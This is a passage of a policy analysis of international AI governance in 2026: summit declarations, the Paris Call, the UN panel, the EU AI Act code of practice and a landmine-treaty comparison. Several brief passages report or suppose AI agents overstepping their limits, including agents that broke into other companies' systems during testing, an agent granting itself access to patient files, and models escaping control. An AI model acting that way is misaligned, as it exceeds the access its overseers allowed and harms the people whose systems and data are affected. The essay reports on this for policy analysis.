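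American influence is most likely at the New Delhi summit. The words that disappeared, "safe" and "inclusion", match known American objections, India had shown that it was comfortable with both words, and the United States signed the result after refusing to sign in Paris. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent, and neither the EU's objections nor Britain's preference for "security" explains both changes. The United States probably caused the removal of both words, either by asking for it or because India anticipated its objections. It may also be the reason for the heavy use of "voluntary", although other governments also like to avoid binding commitments.

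The Trump administration is not to blame for the summits' lack of binding force. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) notes that the earlier meetings were not designed to produce binding standards either, and aimed for practical results such as new institutes. The Biden administration never asked for more at these meetings. At the summits, the United States has not given up any legal commitment it had previously accepted.

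The United States shares responsibility for renaming the testing network. The American and British institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names before the network's members dropped it from the network's name. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the new name to a greater emphasis on the science of measurement and reports that Britain took over as coordinator.

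Two of the changes were entirely US decisions, the refusal to sign in Paris and the withdrawal of support for the safety report. Neither stopped the other governments, as the Paris statement still had 64 signatories and every other country stayed on the report's panel. The United States therefore cannot veto a summit text, but a host that values its signature may give up wording to get it. Many governments that had endorsed an "inclusive" approach in Paris signed a declaration without the word a year later, so they were not prepared to insist on it. Most of them may be just as willing to sign a text that includes severe risks again, if a host wants one.

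## What agreements achieve without the US government

Between September and November 2026, ahead of the Geneva summit, several governments returned to severe risks and launched new efforts to keep frontier AI under human control. The United States was not an original signatory of any of the resulting texts, which are political commitments and so cannot bind an American company. But foreign governments can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, get promises directly from American companies and pool what they learn about American models.

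### Three efforts in autumn 2026

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Their countries then hosted an online meeting of leaders on 28 October (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). On 9 November, President Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call. The table lists its signatories from the text published by the Dutch government (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

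| | Call for Control | October meeting | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | At launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission | 22 countries and the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
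| Companies | None | None named | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Duties | Companies should test models before release and admit independent evaluators; governments should share incident reports and coordinate standards | None announced; Singapore proposed a trial of incident reporting | Developers disclose known risks and build ways to shut models down; governments protect whistleblowers; all share test results and warnings |
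| United States | Not among the signatories at launch | Probably absent | Joined the discussion but did not sign |

About 30 countries had signed the call by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). None of the original signatories had one of the largest frontier developers. The signatories want "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but they did not promise to pass laws requiring it, and no company signed the call. Its most ambitious request is for UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Singapore, which signed the call, proposed its framework convention five days later.

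At the October meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a smaller step. Airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes, and he wanted governments to do the same with AI. Interested countries would agree on incident categories and what to report, then try out a secure way to exchange the information before considering a wider system. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see them fail. The United States was probably absent, since the number of countries at the meeting matches AsiaOne's count of the call's signatories.

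The Paris Call is the most detailed of the three efforts and the only one that companies signed. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". The September accord contains no such promise, which covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Paris Call's passages on evaluation and incident reports are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that rarely admits evaluators could continue to do so. The signatories also agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing incident reports.

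US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussion of Macron's Paris Call, but the US government did not sign it, and neither did Google, Meta or China (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Governments seem to have finished the declaration in a hurry. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. It also leaves "verification" out of a list of urgent priorities, but the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes it. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so the United States could still sign.

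### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN involves many more governments, but its work on AI is further from regulation. In September 2024 the Biden administration joined a UN consensus in favour of a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 without a vote. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms as individuals. They publish an annual summary of research on AI's benefits and risks but do not recommend policies to governments. Governments can use the dialogue to compare their approaches, and meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI.

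The Trump administration opposed the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no. The panel only reviews evidence and cannot dictate anything, but Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". American experts still take part, because the assembly appointed two professors from US universities, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The work has continued without official US support, as it did for the international safety report.

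At a special summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to develop it (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Finland's minister at the summit, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Norwegian-Finnish call (Telecompaper, *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). The summit's own call to action mainly concerned funding for AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of chips to give every country some computing power. Many governments will judge a framework by whether it gives them access to AI as well as protection from its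 risks.

### European law as a condition of sale

The European Union has the most power over American developers because it can fine them. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, summarise the training data and have a policy for complying with European copyright law. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training. Developers of such models must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

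The act states these duties briefly, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the act, published the code in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An American company that wanted to sell a very large new model in Germany would go through roughly these steps:

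1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computing threshold.
2. It tests the model for the four dangers and compares the results with risk levels that it has defined in advance.
3. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
4. It sends the Commission a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. After release, it reports serious incidents, within two days if the model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and within ten if someone may have died because of it.

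The company still chooses its own thresholds, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator now receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the act applies either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies have to show this by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first 26 signatories in August 2025, along with European companies such as Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

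| Company | EU code, August 2025 | September 2026 accord | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |

Six of these seven companies accepted the safety chapter of the European code, while three signed the Paris Call. The law behind the code probably explains much of the difference, since refusing to sign the Paris Call has no legal consequences. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still gives it the same duties as the companies that signed.

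The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it could face a fine of up to $6 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law. Four months is too short to judge whether the Commission will use these powers against a large American company.

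Foreign regulators have sometimes acted on an American product before the US government did. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China and the EU grounded the aircraft in March 2019, and the United States followed within days. Grounding the aircraft removed the danger to people in Europe, but a European Commission ban on selling an AI model might not, because the model could still attack European computers from a data centre in Texas.

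A developer can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-and-text model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The US government can restrict access too, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The EU loses much of its influence over models that are unavailable there, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

### Signatures and shared evidence

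A foreign government that has no such law, or whose market is too small for it to enforce one, can ask companies for promises directly, as France did with the Paris Call. Companies can break these promises as easily as those they make at home, but the foreign government can cite a company's signature when it asks for information.

The Paris Call could also gain some legal force from existing laws. Its signatories commit to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The US has no mandatory federal safety standards for frontier models, so the commitment adds little there. In the EU, a company that ignored the regulator would break its public commitment as well as the law.

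Testing institutes can also examine American companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In November 2026 Britain and Norway said they would explore sharing testing practices and knowledge of what advanced models can do (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. If the sharing goes ahead, it could help Norway, which has no frontier developer, judge models that its hospitals and ministries want to buy. But the British institute relies on voluntary arrangements with companies to test models before release, and it cannot stop a release.

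Incident reporting needs less cooperation from the companies. Suppose a Norwegian hospital finds that an AI agent has given itself access to patient files, and a bank in Singapore sees the same model do something similar a week later. Each might treat its case as a local software fault, but under Wong's pilot the two governments could compare the reports, recognise a pattern and warn other users before the developer said anything. They would not need American permission, because the evidence would be in their own countries.

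### Models and decisions out of reach

This method fails when only the developer has the model. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during testing, before any customer could have reported a problem. Foreign governments might learn of such an incident from the victim, as Australia could have from its Medicare statistics service, but they would not learn this way of an incident that stayed inside the developer's network.

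European law has a similar gap. The AI Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product it provides to others or affect people's rights. The code narrows this gap for models that a company plans to sell in Europe, because signatories must also assess risks during development. The code does little about a model that a company keeps to itself to speed up its AI research. Amodei and the employees who signed the July letter were most worried about this kind of development.

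Foreign governments have no power over how the US government uses AI. The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and no European regulator could inspect a system at the Pentagon. The shutdown promise that signatories make in the Paris Call covers only operations "within their control", which probably leaves out a model running on the military's classified computers.

The US can also punish governments whose rules it dislikes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU has a larger market and has resisted more. The US mission in Brussels objected to the draft code of practice in April 2025, but the Commission published the code. That December, American trade officials threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named Mistral as a possible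 target.

By then the Commission had proposed to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not to remove the duties for general-purpose models. European companies had also wanted a delay, so American pressure was not the only cause. Trade pressure has so far done less damage to the code than to Canada's tax. Its main effect may come later, if the Commission hesitates to impose a large fine because it expects tariffs in return.

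### The landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines shows that an agreement can influence a major power that stays outside it. The United States left the negotiations after failing to get an exception for Korea and has never joined the treaty, but it stopped producing these mines and destroyed about three million of them. Between the 1991 Gulf War and 2024, its only known use of one was in Afghanistan.

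The treaty was not solely responsible, since Congress had already banned mine exports in 1992. A public campaign had also made mines shameful to own or sell. Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them, and 17, including Motorola, agreed to stop. The campaign therefore changed some companies' behaviour without relying on their government, much as the Paris Call is meant to do.

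However, American restraint depended on who was president. In 1998 President Clinton set a goal of joining the mine ban treaty by 2006 if the military found alternatives to mines, but George W. Bush abandoned that goal. Obama limited the use of mines to Korea, Trump lifted the limit in 2020 and Biden restored it in 2022. Biden then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the Pentagon cancelled his policy in December 2025. After almost thirty years, the treaty was still open to the United States, but it had not joined.

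AI is a much harder case than antipersonnel mines. The US military could fight most wars without mines, so it lost little by giving them up, but the administration sees leadership in AI as the basis of the country's economic and military power. Anyone can also photograph the injuries mines cause, whereas most people will never see what a model did during an internal test.

The landmine treaty could also protect people without American help, because a country that clears its minefields is safer whatever the US does. Regulating its own AI developers still leaves a country exposed to an American model that escapes. Members may also leave a treaty when a dangerous neighbour stays outside it. Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because it feared Russia, which had never joined.

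### What Washington could join later

Supporters of these efforts can argue that they prepare for American participation. The Paris Call gives a role to the international network of testing institutes, of which the United States is a member, so American specialists could help write the test methods even though their government did not sign the call. Singapore's pilot would produce incident categories. The American and Chinese governments also need such categories for their own channel and had not announced any by mid-November. If the pilot worked, they could copy its categories without joining anything.

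Other governments will also have chances to ask Washington again. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which includes the United States, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Norway will follow up the September call when it leads Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy the same year (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). Bessent's presence at the Paris discussion suggests that the administration wants to know what others are planning, though he may have gone to argue against their plans.

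Critics can reply that terms are useful only to a government that wants to accept them, and the landmine treaty shows how long acceptance can take. They can also argue that the new texts do not address the central risk, that a few American companies are racing to build systems they may not be able to control. None of the three efforts limits training or slows the race, and a developer could keep every promise in the Paris Call while building its next model as fast as possible.

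Both sides have a good case, but about different dangers. Foreign governments can do a lot without the US about models already on sale. The EU can demand evidence and impose fines, and other countries can compare their findings. If a released model helped people make biological weapons, these arrangements could help governments discover the problem and remove the model from their markets, as long as nobody had published its weights.

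The critics are right about models still in development. For these models, foreign governments have only companies' promises to rely on, apart from the EU's limited rights over models intended for its market. Several companies have already weakened their pledges to pause.

The governments could have done more to prepare in case the US later decides to join. Neither the Norwegian-Finnish call nor the Paris Call defines the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had planned to identify after Seoul. A US president who wanted to join in 2029 might find well-tested methods for measuring a model's dangers but still have to negotiate what level of danger is acceptable.
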